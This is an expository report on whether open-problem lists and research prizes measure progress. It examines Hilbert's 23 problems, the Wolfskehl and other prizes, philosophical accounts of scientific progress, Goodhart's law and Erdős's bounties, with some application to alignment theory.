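# Open Problem Lists and Research Prizes as Measures of Progress in Mathematics, Computer Science and AI Alignment Theory

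## What a problem list or a prize can measure

An open problem is a question that someone has stated in public and that nobody is known to have answered. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat asserted it in the seventeenth century, and no one could prove it until Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s. A problem list is a published selection of open problems that its author presents as important for a field. The best known is the list of 23 that the German mathematician David Hilbert drew up in 1900. Mathematicians and computer scientists still write such lists, partly because anyone can check decades later what has become of each problem.

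Some problems have an inducement prize, which is money promised in advance for a solution. Patrick Windham's *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* gives the example of the Wolfskehl Prize, which a German industrialist endowed in his will for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The prize dates from 1908, and Wiles collected it in 1997, when it was worth $50,000. A recognition prize, such as a Fields Medal in mathematics or a Nobel, honours the best work already done, with no problem set in advance.

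The distinction between inducement prizes and recognition prizes is not always clear. Windham counts contests in which judges pick the best entry of the year as inducements, since the entrants know about the money before they start. One such contest, the Loebner Prize, gave $2,000 and a bronze medal each year to the "most human" computer, however poor it was. Such a contest can have a winner in a year without progress, so as a record of progress it is closer to a recognition prize. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, had much the same form. It was one of several attempts, beginning around 2014, to bring problem lists and prizes into a field where solutions are harder to recognise.

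### Alignment theory and agent foundations

Alignment theory is theoretical research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Agent foundations is the part of it that looks for mathematical models of idealized agents, their reasoning and their goals, where an agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve something. Simple models put the agent outside its world, as a chess player is outside the board. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the field's questions, starts from the observation that a real AI system would be inside its environment. Its model of the world would have to fit within that world, someone could modify its parts, and those parts could work against each other. The overview describes four aspects of such an agent that nobody understands, even in broad terms. It argues that researchers need to work out what building one would even mean, in addition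 to solving the engineering problem.

Progress on questions like these is hard to see. A theory of superconductors has to agree with measurements, but there is no experiment that a theory of ideal agents must pass. Researchers also can't simply rely on proof, as mathematicians do, because much of the work comes before there is a statement to prove. *Deconfusion*, a short introduction to the field's aims, describes researchers with strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, who have not yet managed to define them. Whether a new definition advances the field depends on whether it is the right one, and people can disagree about that for a long time. They can also disagree about how confused they were to begin with, which makes it hard to agree that the confusion has lessened. *We are confused about agency*, an essay from inside the field, treats its own title as a slogan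 that members of a research culture use to recognize each other, and expresses uncertainty about whether the slogan is true.

### Four conditions for a yardstick

Much depends on what an answer would look like. A theorem-shaped problem, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, is stated so exactly that a proof or a counterexample settles it. With formal verification, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, so people don't have to. A request for a definition asks for the right concept or formal model, so part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. One example is "How should a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it has not had time to prove?" The hard part is saying what a good rule would have to do and why, since anyone can write down some rule.

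A problem list or prize must meet four conditions to be a good measure of a field's progress. The statement of each problem must stay fixed, so that solutions answer the question originally asked. People must agree on how to judge solutions. The problems must be relevant to the field's aim, and together they must cover what matters in the field.

Judging can go wrong even when the goal looks clear. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a "practical and useful" means of finding longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison built a chronometer that met this goal and passed its sea tests. According to Windham, the Board of Longitude never gave Harrison the prize money, and historians attribute this to the astronomers who had come to dominate the Board and favoured an astronomical method instead.

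Coverage is the condition whose failure is hardest to notice. Suppose a country's bridges keep falling down and nobody can say in general what makes a bridge safe. Its society of engineers publishes a list of ten problems, each of which gives the shape and material of a beam and asks what load will break it. The problems are worded exactly, a testing machine can check every answer, and beams are relevant to bridges. Fifteen years later, the engineers have solved nine of the ten, and the society's president announces that the science of bridges is nearly complete. But bridges still fall as often as before, most of them when wind sets the deck swinging. The list included no problem about this because the engineers had no concept of resonance when they wrote it.

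All nine solutions are correct, and so is the president's count, but solving nine-tenths of the list is not the same as solving nine-tenths of the subject. A list can include only problems that somebody can already state, and the more exactly the authors want them stated, the more they have to leave out. They could have covered everything with the single question "What makes a bridge safe?", but then nobody would have known how to judge the answers. Because greater exactness means less coverage in a young field, a very exact list gives readers some reason to doubt that it covers the subject well.

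Recognition prizes partly avoid this difficulty because they don't rely on a list that could leave problems out. A contributor to *how effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, an online discussion of a report on prizes, suggests that prizes can draw attention to a topic and so reveal problems that nobody had thought of. However, there is no common scale for comparing winners from different years.

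*Scientific Progress*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2002, revised 2024), illustrates two measures of progress with a journey from Helsinki. Someone who wants to get as far as possible from Helsinki can measure success by the distance from home. Someone who wants to reach San Francisco needs to know the distance left, which can be worked out from the distance from home only if there is just one road. A count of solved problems is like the distance from home. Alignment theory has a goal, but nobody knows the possible routes to it, so the count can't show how much work remains.

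### Measuring progress and causing it

People use lists and prizes to measure how far a field has come or to help it advance, and they do not always say which. Finnur Dellsén's *Promoting Scientific Progress* distinguishes events that constitute progress from events that merely promote it, roughly by raising the amount of progress one should expect. More funding, for example, typically promotes progress but does not constitute it. An inducement prize may promote a good deal of progress even if nobody ever wins it, and a win may mark an advance that the prize did nothing to bring about.

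The counterfactual effect of a list or prize is the work that would not have existed without it. The Wolfskehl Prize, offered for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, worked well as a measuring device: the statement was fixed, mathematicians could check a proof, and the right person got the money. But the payment to Wiles is not evidence of whether he would have proved the theorem without the prize. Windham reports that serious mathematicians at first offered few ideas, because the problem looked like a lost cause, while the prize attracted a new audience of eager amateurs, none of whom succeeded.

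Sponsors tend to offer prizes in fields that are already advancing, so a burst of work after the announcement might have happened anyway. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, by Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, addresses this problem using the awards of the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939. For part of that period, the society set its prize categories by strict rotation, rather than having a committee pick "hot" technologies. The paper reports large effects on the number of competitors and some effect on the quality of patents, which was stronger under rotation. Few prizes set their topics this way, and for those that don't, a claim that the prize caused new work needs other evidence of what people would have done without it.

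### Problems solved or things understood

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, publication and citation counts cannot define progress because they don't take into account what the publications contain. Assessing progress requires identifying the problems a piece of work solves and comparing that with what the community knew at the time. Problem lists seem to fit this standard fairly well, since each entry is about content, but philosophers disagree over whether progress consists in solving problems.

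The American philosopher Larry Laudan argued that it is, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). In the summary by Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, Laudan scores a theory's problem-solving effectiveness like this:

effectiveness = solved empirical problems − (anomalies + conceptual problems)

with every problem weighted by its importance. Empirical problems are questions about the world. An anomaly is a problem that the theory has failed to solve and a rival has solved. A conceptual problem is a defect in the theory itself: it contradicts itself, or it is too vague, or it clashes with some other well-founded theory. Science progresses when the score goes up. Truth does not come into it, since a theory solves a problem if it entails at least an approximate statement of the thing to be explained. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, a reply to critics, gives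 the reason. It is irrational to adopt a goal that we do not know how to achieve and could not recognise if we had achieved it, and true theories are such a goal. We can tell when a theory has solved a problem.

Lists come off best under this account, and anyone who wants to use one can learn from the account's difficulties. Critics asked how to count problems, for example whether the orbit of Mars is one problem for Newton's mechanics or infinitely many, one for each moment at which we might ask where Mars is. Laudan replied that only the consequences people have examined count, and those are always finite in number. But he conceded in the same reply that the theory still needed unambiguous criteria for telling problems apart and weighting them. A list's author stipulates what counts as one problem by numbering the items. The problems usually have no weights unless somebody attaches prize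 money, which is a crude weight. The Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems carry a million dollars each, whatever their relative importance.

Moser's own objection is that Laudan's account is circular. Laudan derives standards of rationality from progress, but scientists already need standards to judge which solutions are adequate, and so how much progress there has been. Even if Laudan's philosophy can survive this objection, it applies to problem lists, because a community needs standards for judging solutions before it can count solved problems. Number theorists have such standards, while researchers in agent foundations are still looking for them as a large part of their work.

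The philosopher Alexander Bird also objects that if truth is irrelevant, accumulating false solutions from an entirely false theory counts as progress. His example is the fourteenth-century scholar Nicole Oresme, who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. The objection is weak in pure mathematics, where a valid proof guarantees the result, but stronger when the "solution" is a model of agency that may be the wrong one.

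Dellsén defends a different account. An episode in science is progressive, on the version in *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016), precisely when scientists end it with a grasp of how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than before. Dellsén's later chapter *The Noetic Approach* spells out what understanding is: the grasp of a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what. Christiaan Huygens's law for a simple pendulum is an example. The time of one swing is approximately

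T ≈ 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length and g the gravitational acceleration at the place. Someone who grasps the law knows that the period depends on these two quantities, and how it would change if they did. They also know that the mass of the bob makes no significant difference. Learning that something does not matter is a gain in understanding, on this view, even though it explains nothing by itself. And the gain has to be open to others: Dellsén (2021), in *Understanding scientific progress*, ties progress to results that scientists make publicly available.

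Laudan and Dellsén were both writing about empirical science, so it takes some liberty to apply them to mathematics, but the liberty is worth taking because they part company over lists. Imagine that a computer finds a proof of a listed problem. Formal verification confirms it, and no human being can see why the result is true. If progress is problems solved, that is a clear step forward. If progress is understanding, it is a small one until somebody works out what the result depends on. Now imagine instead that a researcher hits on a definition nobody had asked for, and it turns out that three listed problems were one difficulty in three disguises. Understanding has leapt ahead, and the tally has not moved. (Laudan could claim some of the credit here, having insisted that clearing up conceptual problems is central to progress. But a conceptual problem, in Laudan's scheme, is a fault in an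 existing theory. A field that has no theory yet has nothing to subtract it from.)

The philosopher Yafeng Shan takes a position somewhere between the two, arguing that science progresses when scientists propose more useful research problems together with their solutions. On this view, stating a good problem is part of the achievement.

The understanding account also has problems. Bird objects that the discovery of X-rays in 1895 was progress although it involved no grasp of dependencies. A bigger problem for this report is that nobody has a way to measure how much a field understands. Dellsén considers progress on only one topic at a time, since there may be no universally correct way to weigh an advance on COVID-19 against one on misophonia, an obsessive preoccupation with noises that other people make. Anyone who writes a problem list has to weigh topics against each other anyway. Solved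 problems are probably best treated as what the Stanford entry calls an indicator, which helps us judge whether there has been progress without defining it, and which is useful only as long as it correlates with progress.

### Goodhart's law

A correlation between a measure and what it is meant to track may fail once people use the measure for control. Charles Goodhart, once chief economist of the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" under such use, a remark that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. Most people know the law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a wording that FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* traces to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. This version claims too much. *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that Goodhart was not arguing against targets in general,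 and *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, from the same blog, adds that he advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, with which modern inflation targeting began.

Solved problems on a list can indicate progress because people usually solve a field's hard problems by first coming to understand the field better. A prize can weaken that correlation. When the solution is a proof, the prize doesn't affect whether it is valid, but researchers may drop unlisted questions for listed ones, or take the shortest route to the answer and never write up what they learned on the way. Where judges choose the best entry, a prize can also make the judging less reliable, because entrants can study what the judges favor. If a funder starts counting solved problems, the easiest way for list writers to raise the count is to list problems they already expect to be solved.

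The two uses of problem lists and prizes therefore conflict, because the more strongly a prize draws people to a problem, the less we can infer from its solution about the state of questions without prizes.

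## Hilbert's 23 problems, from 1900 to the present

David Hilbert was already one of the leading mathematicians of his generation when he presented his problems at the second International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris on 8 August 1900. According to the historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness, in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert’s Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, he prepared the lecture rather hurriedly. Hilbert had the idea by December 1899, when he asked Hermann Minkowski for an opinion, but he apparently put off the writing until May or June, too late for the Congress programme. He spoke in the section on bibliography and history, and had time for only ten problems. All 23 soon appeared in print, and Mary Newson's English translation followed in 1902. A twenty-fourth, on how to tell which proof of a theorem is the simplest, stayed in Hilbert's notes until the historian Rüdiger Thiele found it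 a century later.

Hilbert offered no money for solutions. A solver could hope to gain a reputation, but in 1900 it was not obvious that a solution would bring much of one.

### What Hilbert wanted from a problem

*Mathematical Problems* (Hilbert, 1900) begins with what makes a problem good. It should be clear and easy to grasp, because complicated problems repel people. It should also be hard enough to entice mathematicians but not out of their reach, "lest it mock at our efforts", and it should be "a guide post on the mazy paths to hidden truths".

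Readers can check whether a problem is clear when it appears, and can at least guess how difficult it is, but they can't check in advance whether it will be a good guide post. Hilbert admitted that a problem's value depends on what science gains from it, which is often impossible to judge beforehand. His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which looks like a curiosity about powers of whole numbers. While trying to prove it in the nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer invented "ideal numbers," which became central to number theory. Kummer never proved the theorem in general, so a count of solved problems in 1900 would have excluded ideal numbers, which Hilbert considered among the best things ever to come out of a problem.

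Hilbert thought that problems could measure something. He quoted Johann Bernoulli, who had challenged other mathematicians to find the curve of quickest descent between two points as a way to test their methods. But Hilbert judged the health of a whole field by its supply of open problems. He said that a branch of science is alive as long as it has plenty of them, and that a shortage foreshadows its extinction. By that standard, a field that had solved every problem on its list and had no new ones would be in trouble.

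Hilbert required a solution to follow from exactly formulated hypotheses in a finite number of logical steps. He also accepted a proof of impossibility as a solution. Mathematicians had settled several ancient problems this way, including squaring the circle, and Hilbert called such solutions fully satisfactory, "although in another sense than that originally intended". He was convinced that every definite mathematical problem can be settled in one of these two ways, and said that in mathematics there is no *ignorabimus* (Latin for "we shall not know").

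### The score so far

One reasonable way to sort the 23 problems, as they stood in December 2026, is this:

| State | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 3, 7, 10, 11, 14, 17, 18, 19, 21 | 9 |
| Answered, but people dispute whether the answer settles the question | 1, 2, 5, 13, 15 | 5 |
| Some parts solved, others open or in dispute | 6, 8 | 2 |
| Open, with partial results | 9, 12, 16, 20, 22 | 5 |
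| Too vague to settle | 4, 23 | 2 |

Other people sort the problems differently. Problem 20, for instance, is about whether certain equations always have solutions that fit given conditions on a boundary, and Hilbert allowed mathematicians to extend the notion of a solution if necessary. Anyone who accepts a broad enough notion can move the problem to the top row. The total of 23 is also open to dispute. Grattan-Guinness counts two separate problems under number 1 and two under number 5, and is not sure that numbers 2, 6 and 15 contain problems rather than programmes of research. Hilbert's numbering therefore does not fully resolve the question, raised by Laudan's critics, of how anyone could count problems.

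Problem 3 was stated exactly, and Hilbert's student Max Dehn solved it within the year with a proof short enough for others to check. Two triangular pyramids with equal bases and equal heights have the same volume. Hilbert suspected that one cannot always cut up the first and reassemble the pieces into the second, and he asked for a pair of pyramids that would show this. Dehn assigned every solid a quantity computed from the lengths of its edges and the angles between its faces. He showed that cutting and reassembling never changes this quantity, and he found solids of equal volume for which it differs.

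In problem 21, Hilbert asked for a proof that a certain kind of differential equation exists for any prescribed pattern of behaviour around its singular points, where its coefficients become infinite. Josip Plemelj published a proof in 1908, and for decades most mathematicians considered the problem solved. Some eighty years later, in 1989, Andrei Bolibrukh produced a counterexample. Plemelj's answer holds for a broad class of equations but fails for a narrower one, the Fuchsian systems, so the answer to the problem depends on which class is meant.

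Problem 13 has a fixed wording and an uncertain intention. Hilbert considered the equation

f⁷ + xf³ + yf² + zf + 1 = 0,

whose root f depends on the three quantities x, y and z. He expected that nobody could build this root by combining continuous functions of only two quantities at a time, and he asked for a proof. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that one can build every continuous function, of however many quantities, from continuous functions of one quantity and addition. Taken literally, then, the problem is closed and Hilbert guessed wrong. But some mathematicians argue that Hilbert had algebraic functions in mind, a much smaller class, and for those the question is still open.

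In a lecture around 1920, as the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel later recalled, Hilbert said that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are spread among the whole numbers and the best-known part of problem 8. He said that the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that nobody present would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians settled that last question, which belongs to problem 7, about ten years later. Fermat's Last Theorem followed in the 1990s. The Riemann hypothesis came last, with a proof of November 2026 that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Two other parts of problem 8 are still open: whether every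 even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, and whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2.) Hilbert got the order exactly backwards, so it would be unwise to read much into how many problems a field has solved without considering which ones.

### Answers that needed new definitions

Problem 1 comes from Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets, in which two sets have the same size if their members pair off with none left over. Cantor had shown that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Hilbert asked for a proof of the continuum hypothesis, that every infinite set of real numbers has the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers.

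Kurt Gödel showed by 1940 that the continuum hypothesis cannot be disproved from the usual axioms of set theory. He described a restricted universe of sets in which the axioms and the hypothesis all hold. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that the hypothesis cannot be proved from the axioms either. His method, which he called forcing, starts from one universe of sets and adds so many new real numbers that some infinite sets are larger than the set of integers but smaller than the set of real numbers, while the axioms remain true. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent.

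Hilbert's own rules seem to make Cohen's theorem a solution to the continuum problem. He listed the axiom of parallels among the old problems with fully satisfactory solutions, and mathematicians had solved that one by showing that Euclid's other axioms do not decide it. But while mathematicians accepted several geometries, Gödel and some later set theorists did not accept several universes of sets. They believed that the continuum hypothesis is either true or false and that mathematicians need better axioms to find out which. For them, Cohen's theorem is a result about the axioms that leaves the problem open.

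Ernst Zermelo published the first version of the axioms in 1908, and others completed it in the 1920s, so in 1900 nobody could have stated the theorem that Gödel and Cohen proved. As part of problem 1, Hilbert also asked whether the real numbers can be ordered so that every nonempty subset has a first member. He hoped for an explicit ordering, but Zermelo's 1904 proof shows only that one exists.

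In Problem 2, Hilbert asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic can never lead to a contradiction. According to Grattan-Guinness, the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano remarked during the session's discussion that his colleagues had essentially solved this already, and one of them, Alessandro Padoa, later published an article on it. Hilbert let the problem stand despite Peano's remark.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, of 1931, showed that the consistency of the axioms of arithmetic cannot be proved from those axioms if they are consistent. Gödel coded statements about proofs as statements about numbers, so that "these axioms are consistent" becomes a sentence of arithmetic. The theorem also applies to any stronger system whose axioms a machine could list. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen still proved the consistency of the arithmetic of whole numbers, using a form of induction along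 an infinite ordering much longer than that of the whole numbers. The axioms of arithmetic are not enough to justify this induction.

Whether Gentzen solved problem 2 depends on which methods a solver may use. In 1900 Hilbert was vague about this, and expected that a "suitable modification" of familiar reasoning about irrational numbers would do. During the 1920s he became much stricter and allowed only reasoning about finite strings of symbols. Most logicians think Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof, and people who say Gödel answered problem 2 in the negative usually mean this stricter version. The 1900 version is harder to judge, partly because Hilbert's axioms described the real numbers and Gentzen's proof covers only the whole numbers.

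Problem 10 is the best example. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation to be solved in whole numbers. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, while x² + y² = 3 has none. Hilbert asked for a process that could take any such equation and determine, in a finite number of operations, whether it has a solution.

If there had been such a process, someone could have written it down and other mathematicians could have checked that it worked, without a general definition of a process. Proving that there is none requires a claim about all possible processes, including those nobody has thought of yet, and in 1900 no definition made this possible. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied definitions in 1936. Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and argued that it could carry out any calculation a person could do by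 rote. Nobody can prove that a formal definition captures an informal idea, but the evidence here is probably as good as it can be for a definition. Church's definition looked nothing like Turing's but turned out to be equivalent to it, as did the others that people proposed, and no one has found a counterexample since.

With an exact notion of an algorithm, the negative answer took three steps. Call a set of whole numbers *listable* if a computer program can print out its members one after another, perhaps for ever. Turing's work provides a listable set K for which no program can decide, given any number a, whether a belongs to K. (Roughly, K contains the code numbers of all the programs that eventually stop.) Next, call a set *Diophantine* if there is a polynomial P with whole-number coefficients such that

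a belongs to the set ⇔ P(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 has a solution in whole numbers x₁, …, xₙ.

Every Diophantine set is listable, since a program can try all the possible values. Martin Davis conjectured around 1950 that, conversely, every listable set is Diophantine. If so, some polynomial defines K, and Hilbert's process, applied to that polynomial, would decide which numbers belong to K. No program can decide that, so Hilbert's process could not exist.

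In 1961 Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved the conjecture for equations in which the unknowns may also appear as exponents. Robinson had shown that the exponents could be eliminated by finding a single Diophantine relation in which one quantity grows exponentially with another. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, who was 22, used the Fibonacci numbers to find such a relation, which completed the proof.

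A positive answer to problem 10 required only a theorem, but a negative answer also required a definition of an algorithm, and nobody in 1900 could have known which answer was correct. The definition came 36 years later, and it took another 34 years to use it to prove that the answer was negative. This is somewhat encouraging for alignment theorists who include requests for definitions in their problem lists, although the definition of an algorithm came from logic rather than from work on Diophantine equations.

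Hilbert might not have minded the outcome, since he accepted proofs of impossibility. It is harder to reconcile with his conviction that there is no *ignorabimus*, meaning nothing in mathematics that we can never know. The theorem implies that for any consistent and reasonably strong system of axioms, there is a particular equation that has no solution, but this cannot be proved from those axioms.

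### Programmes in the form of problems

Two of the problems have no definite endpoint. Problem 4 concerns geometries in which the straight line is the shortest distance between two points but some of Euclid's other axioms fail. Hilbert noted that Minkowski had constructed one such geometry, mentioned another of his own, and concluded that a systematic treatment of all of them seemed desirable. Later mathematicians have studied these geometries at length, but there is no agreed standard for when the treatment would be complete.

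Hilbert's 23rd problem is to further develop the calculus of variations, the study of how to find the curve or surface that makes some quantity as small as possible. Hilbert said that he preferred definite problems, but he ended with this general one to promote a branch that he thought was underappreciated. Grattan-Guinness asks why one should not then urge the same for every branch. There is no good reason to single this one out, except that Hilbert had recently been working on it.

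Number 6 is the most ambitious of the programmes and has seen the most activity recently. Hilbert asked mathematicians to axiomatize the parts of physics in which mathematics is important, as they had done for geometry, starting with probability and mechanics. In 1933 Kolmogorov published axioms for probability that nearly everyone now accepts. For mechanics, Hilbert cited Ludwig Boltzmann's work as suggesting the problem of rigorously deriving, by taking limits, the laws of continuous matter from a description in terms of atoms. For example, air consists of molecules that obey Newton's laws, but engineers describe it with equations for a continuous fluid. Hilbert wanted a proof that the fluid equations follow from Newton's laws.

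Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, gave such a proof for a thin gas of hard spheres that bounce off one another like billiard balls. The gas sits in a box without walls, so that a sphere leaving on one side reappears on the opposite side. The derivation has two stages. Take N spheres of diameter ε in three dimensions, and let N grow without limit while ε shrinks to zero, in such a way that

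Nε² = α

stays fixed. The number α measures how often the spheres collide. In this limit, the density f(t, x, v) of spheres that are at place x with velocity v at time t obeys Boltzmann's equation,

(∂ₜ + v·∇ₓ) f = α Q(f, f).

The left side describes spheres moving in straight lines, and Q adds the effect of collisions. In the second stage, α goes to infinity, so collisions become extremely frequent. This limit gives the equations of fluid motion, either the Euler equations for a compressible fluid without friction or, for a gas near equilibrium, the Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations for an incompressible fluid with friction.

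Other mathematicians had already done much of the work on the second stage, but the first remained an obstacle. Boltzmann had assumed that two spheres about to collide are statistically independent, but they are not if they have already collided or are linked by a chain of other collisions. Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that such repeat encounters do not matter for a very short time, less than the blink of an eye according to Quanta Magazine's *Epic Effort to Ground Physics in Math* (2025). That is too short for the second stage, where the number of collisions one must control grows with α. Deng and colleagues extended the result to hold for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution. They classified the possible histories of collisions, cut complicated histories into simple pieces, and bounded the probability of each.

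The result also explained how Boltzmann's equation, which works in only one direction of time, can follow from Newton's laws, which work equally well in both. Boltzmann's critics could not see how anyone could derive one from the other. He replied that almost all initial arrangements of the molecules lead to the one-way behaviour, and the theorem confirms this over physically realistic times. On Dellsén's account of progress as understanding, that explanation may matter more than the change in the problem's status on Hilbert's list.

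How much of problem 6 this settles is disputed. Deng and colleagues claimed to have resolved only the part that Hilbert linked to Boltzmann, which starts from Newton's laws and reaches the equations of fluid motion through Boltzmann's equation. Gao (2025), in *Comment on “Hilbert’s Sixth Problem”*, accepted the mathematics but objected that the limit describes only dilute gases, so the problem remains open for real fluids. The formula supports this objection. The spheres' total volume is proportional to Nε³, which equals αε and shrinks to zero along with ε, so in the limit the gas is almost entirely empty space.

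Sergio Simonella, a mathematician at Sapienza University in Rome who studies the same equations, explains that Boltzmann's equation suits air at high altitude. In water, or in a gas of moderate density, molecules are about as far apart as the forces between them reach, and a different law connects pressure, density and temperature. Deriving the equations for ordinary fluids directly from Newton's laws is a separate, unfinished programme named after Charles Morrey. Kenig (2026) notes in *On particles and waves* that mathematicians have advanced this programme only by adding assumptions such as artificial random forces. Kenig wrote the article as a tribute to Yu Deng, who received a Fields Medal in 2026 partly for the theorem, and describes the theorem as a successful treatment of Hilbert's limiting processes for a rarefied gas. That description seems right and is consistent with both Gao's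 and Simonella's views.

The disagreement is about which part of Hilbert's text states the problem. If it is the sentence about Boltzmann, who worked on gases, Deng and colleagues have a strong claim to have solved it. If it is the title, "Mathematical treatment of the axioms of physics", hardly any result could be enough, especially since physicists replaced Newton's mechanics with relativity and quantum theory within thirty years of the lecture. The mathematician Dave Levermore told Quanta Magazine that the problem as stated is "never going to be solved". Even the sentence about Boltzmann was not an exact question in 1900. Simonella points out that nobody then could have distinguished the programme for thin gases from the one for ordinary fluids. Harold Grad identified the right limit for thin gases only in 1949.

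### What Hilbert left out

Grattan-Guinness judges that Hilbert's list covers number theory, algebra and most of analysis very well, geometry less evenly, and applied mathematics poorly. Only problem 6 deals explicitly with applied mathematics, and Hilbert did not mention electromagnetism there, although it had been a major research area for decades and a colleague in Göttingen had just published a survey of it. The list also omits numerical methods.

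Grattan-Guinness excuses the list for omitting matrix theory, mathematical statistics and mathematical logic, which had barely begun, because few mathematicians in 1900 would have recognised them as branches of their subject. A vast German encyclopaedia of mathematics, which began to appear in the 1890s, had no articles on matrix theory or mathematical logic either. He is more surprised that the list omits functional analysis, which treats whole collections of functions as sets and studies them much as geometry studies collections of points. Mathematicians were already discussing its questions, and Hilbert himself spent much of 1903 to 1910 on closely related work. The "Hilbert space" of modern physics comes from that decade, but not from any problem on the list.

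Grattan-Guinness is generous in counting topology among the subjects that Hilbert's problems covered. Problem 16 concerns the arrangement of curves in the plane, and problem 5 has a topological side, but Hilbert did not ask about the tools for distinguishing kinds of spaces that Henri Poincaré had been developing since 1895. Most of twentieth-century topology grew from those tools. The list also omits measure theory, the general theory of length, area and volume. Henri Lebesgue published the decisive work on it in 1902, two years after Hilbert presented his problems. Kolmogorov later used measure theory to build his axioms for probability, which provided a solution to part of problem 6.

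Similarly, Hilbert asked nothing about logic apart from problem 2 and the set theory in problem 1, and he placed problem 10 among the questions of number theory. Logicians answered all three. Grattan-Guinness observes that the neglected theories became popular from the 1920s onwards and then helped to solve several of Hilbert's problems. The number of solved problems therefore reflected growth in subjects missing from the list, but only where that growth helped to solve one of the 23. Large advances in functional analysis or topology could have left the number unchanged.

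### Did the list guide research?

Hardly anyone in the audience seems to have thought the lecture was historic. Charlotte Angas Scott, who reported on the Congress for the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin*, called the discussion afterwards "rather desultory", and Grattan-Guinness records only two comments. When Hilbert wrote to his friend Adolf Hurwitz about the Congress two weeks later, he did not mention his own lecture. A reviewer who listed the problems for the main abstracting journal accidentally left out three.

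Grattan-Guinness concludes that Hilbert made a quick, personal selection, and that its later glamour may have somewhat distorted the priorities of twentieth-century mathematics. Jeremy Gray's *The Hilbert Challenge* (2000) and Benjamin Yandell's *The Honors Class* (2002) are much more favourable to the list. Yandell tells the solvers' life stories, and takes his title from Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, who wrote that anyone who solved one of the problems joined the honours class of the mathematical community. These books leave little doubt that the problems mattered enormously to some very good mathematicians. But a history of the solvers is bound to find people for whom the list was important, because they are included for solving its problems. It cannot show what they would have done without the list, or what mathematicians who ignored it achieved.

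Some of Hilbert's problems predate his list. Christian Goldbach wrote down his conjecture about sums of primes in 1742, Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, and Cantor had been struggling with the continuum since the 1870s. Mathematicians would surely have worked on these without Hilbert. Fermat's Last Theorem, which he praised in the lecture but left off the list, still attracted plenty of effort, although it did have the Wolfskehl Prize.

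The case that Hilbert's list changed what mathematicians worked on is stronger for the questions that were his own, because they might otherwise have gone unasked. Otto Blumenthal, his first doctoral student, remarked many years later that rather few of the problems came from the general state of mathematics or from the work of other researchers. Grattan-Guinness quotes this as a criticism. It is a fair criticism of the list's coverage, but it is also evidence that the list had a counterfactual effect. Problem 10 is a good candidate for a question that might have gone unasked. Robinson said that for years she wished for its solution when she blew out the candles on her birthday cake, and that it did not matter to her who found it. Problem 17, about using squares to express polynomials that are never negative, is another candidate. Emil Artin solved it in 1927 with a new theory of ordered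 number systems that algebraists have used ever since.

Hilbert's standing must explain much of the problems' fame. He went on to make Göttingen the centre of the mathematical world, and his students and visitors spread the problems. If a schoolteacher had published the same 23 questions in 1900, probably few people would remember them. But standing was not enough either. Poincaré was at least as famous as Hilbert, and he gave his own survey of the future of mathematics at the 1908 Congress in Rome. He did not number any problems or take up any of Hilbert's, and mathematicians do not track what has become of his survey.

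## Erdős's bounties and the theories that no list asked for

From the 1930s until his death in 1996, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős scattered thousands of problems through more than 1,500 papers and many letters, without ever drawing up a list like Hilbert's. He promised cash for solutions to many of them, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he paid out of his own pocket. Some problems carried a token $10 or $25, while those he thought important or difficult could be worth thousands. Hilbert had wanted each problem to be a guide post to something deeper, but Erdős was happy to ask anything that was easy to state and that he could not answer.

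Unlike Hilbert, Erdős gave his problems weights by attaching sums of money to them, but the weights were only his own guesses. He once offered $10,000 for a proof about unusually long gaps between consecutive primes. His friend Ronald Graham recalled that the amount seemed a bit "rash" even then. When five mathematicians earned it, Graham contributed $5,000 himself, as Quanta Magazine (2017) reported. According to the Combinatorics Foundation's *Erdős Problems*, the remaining rewards will be honoured "within reason" if Erdős documented the offer in one of his own publications.

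### Szemerédi's theorem

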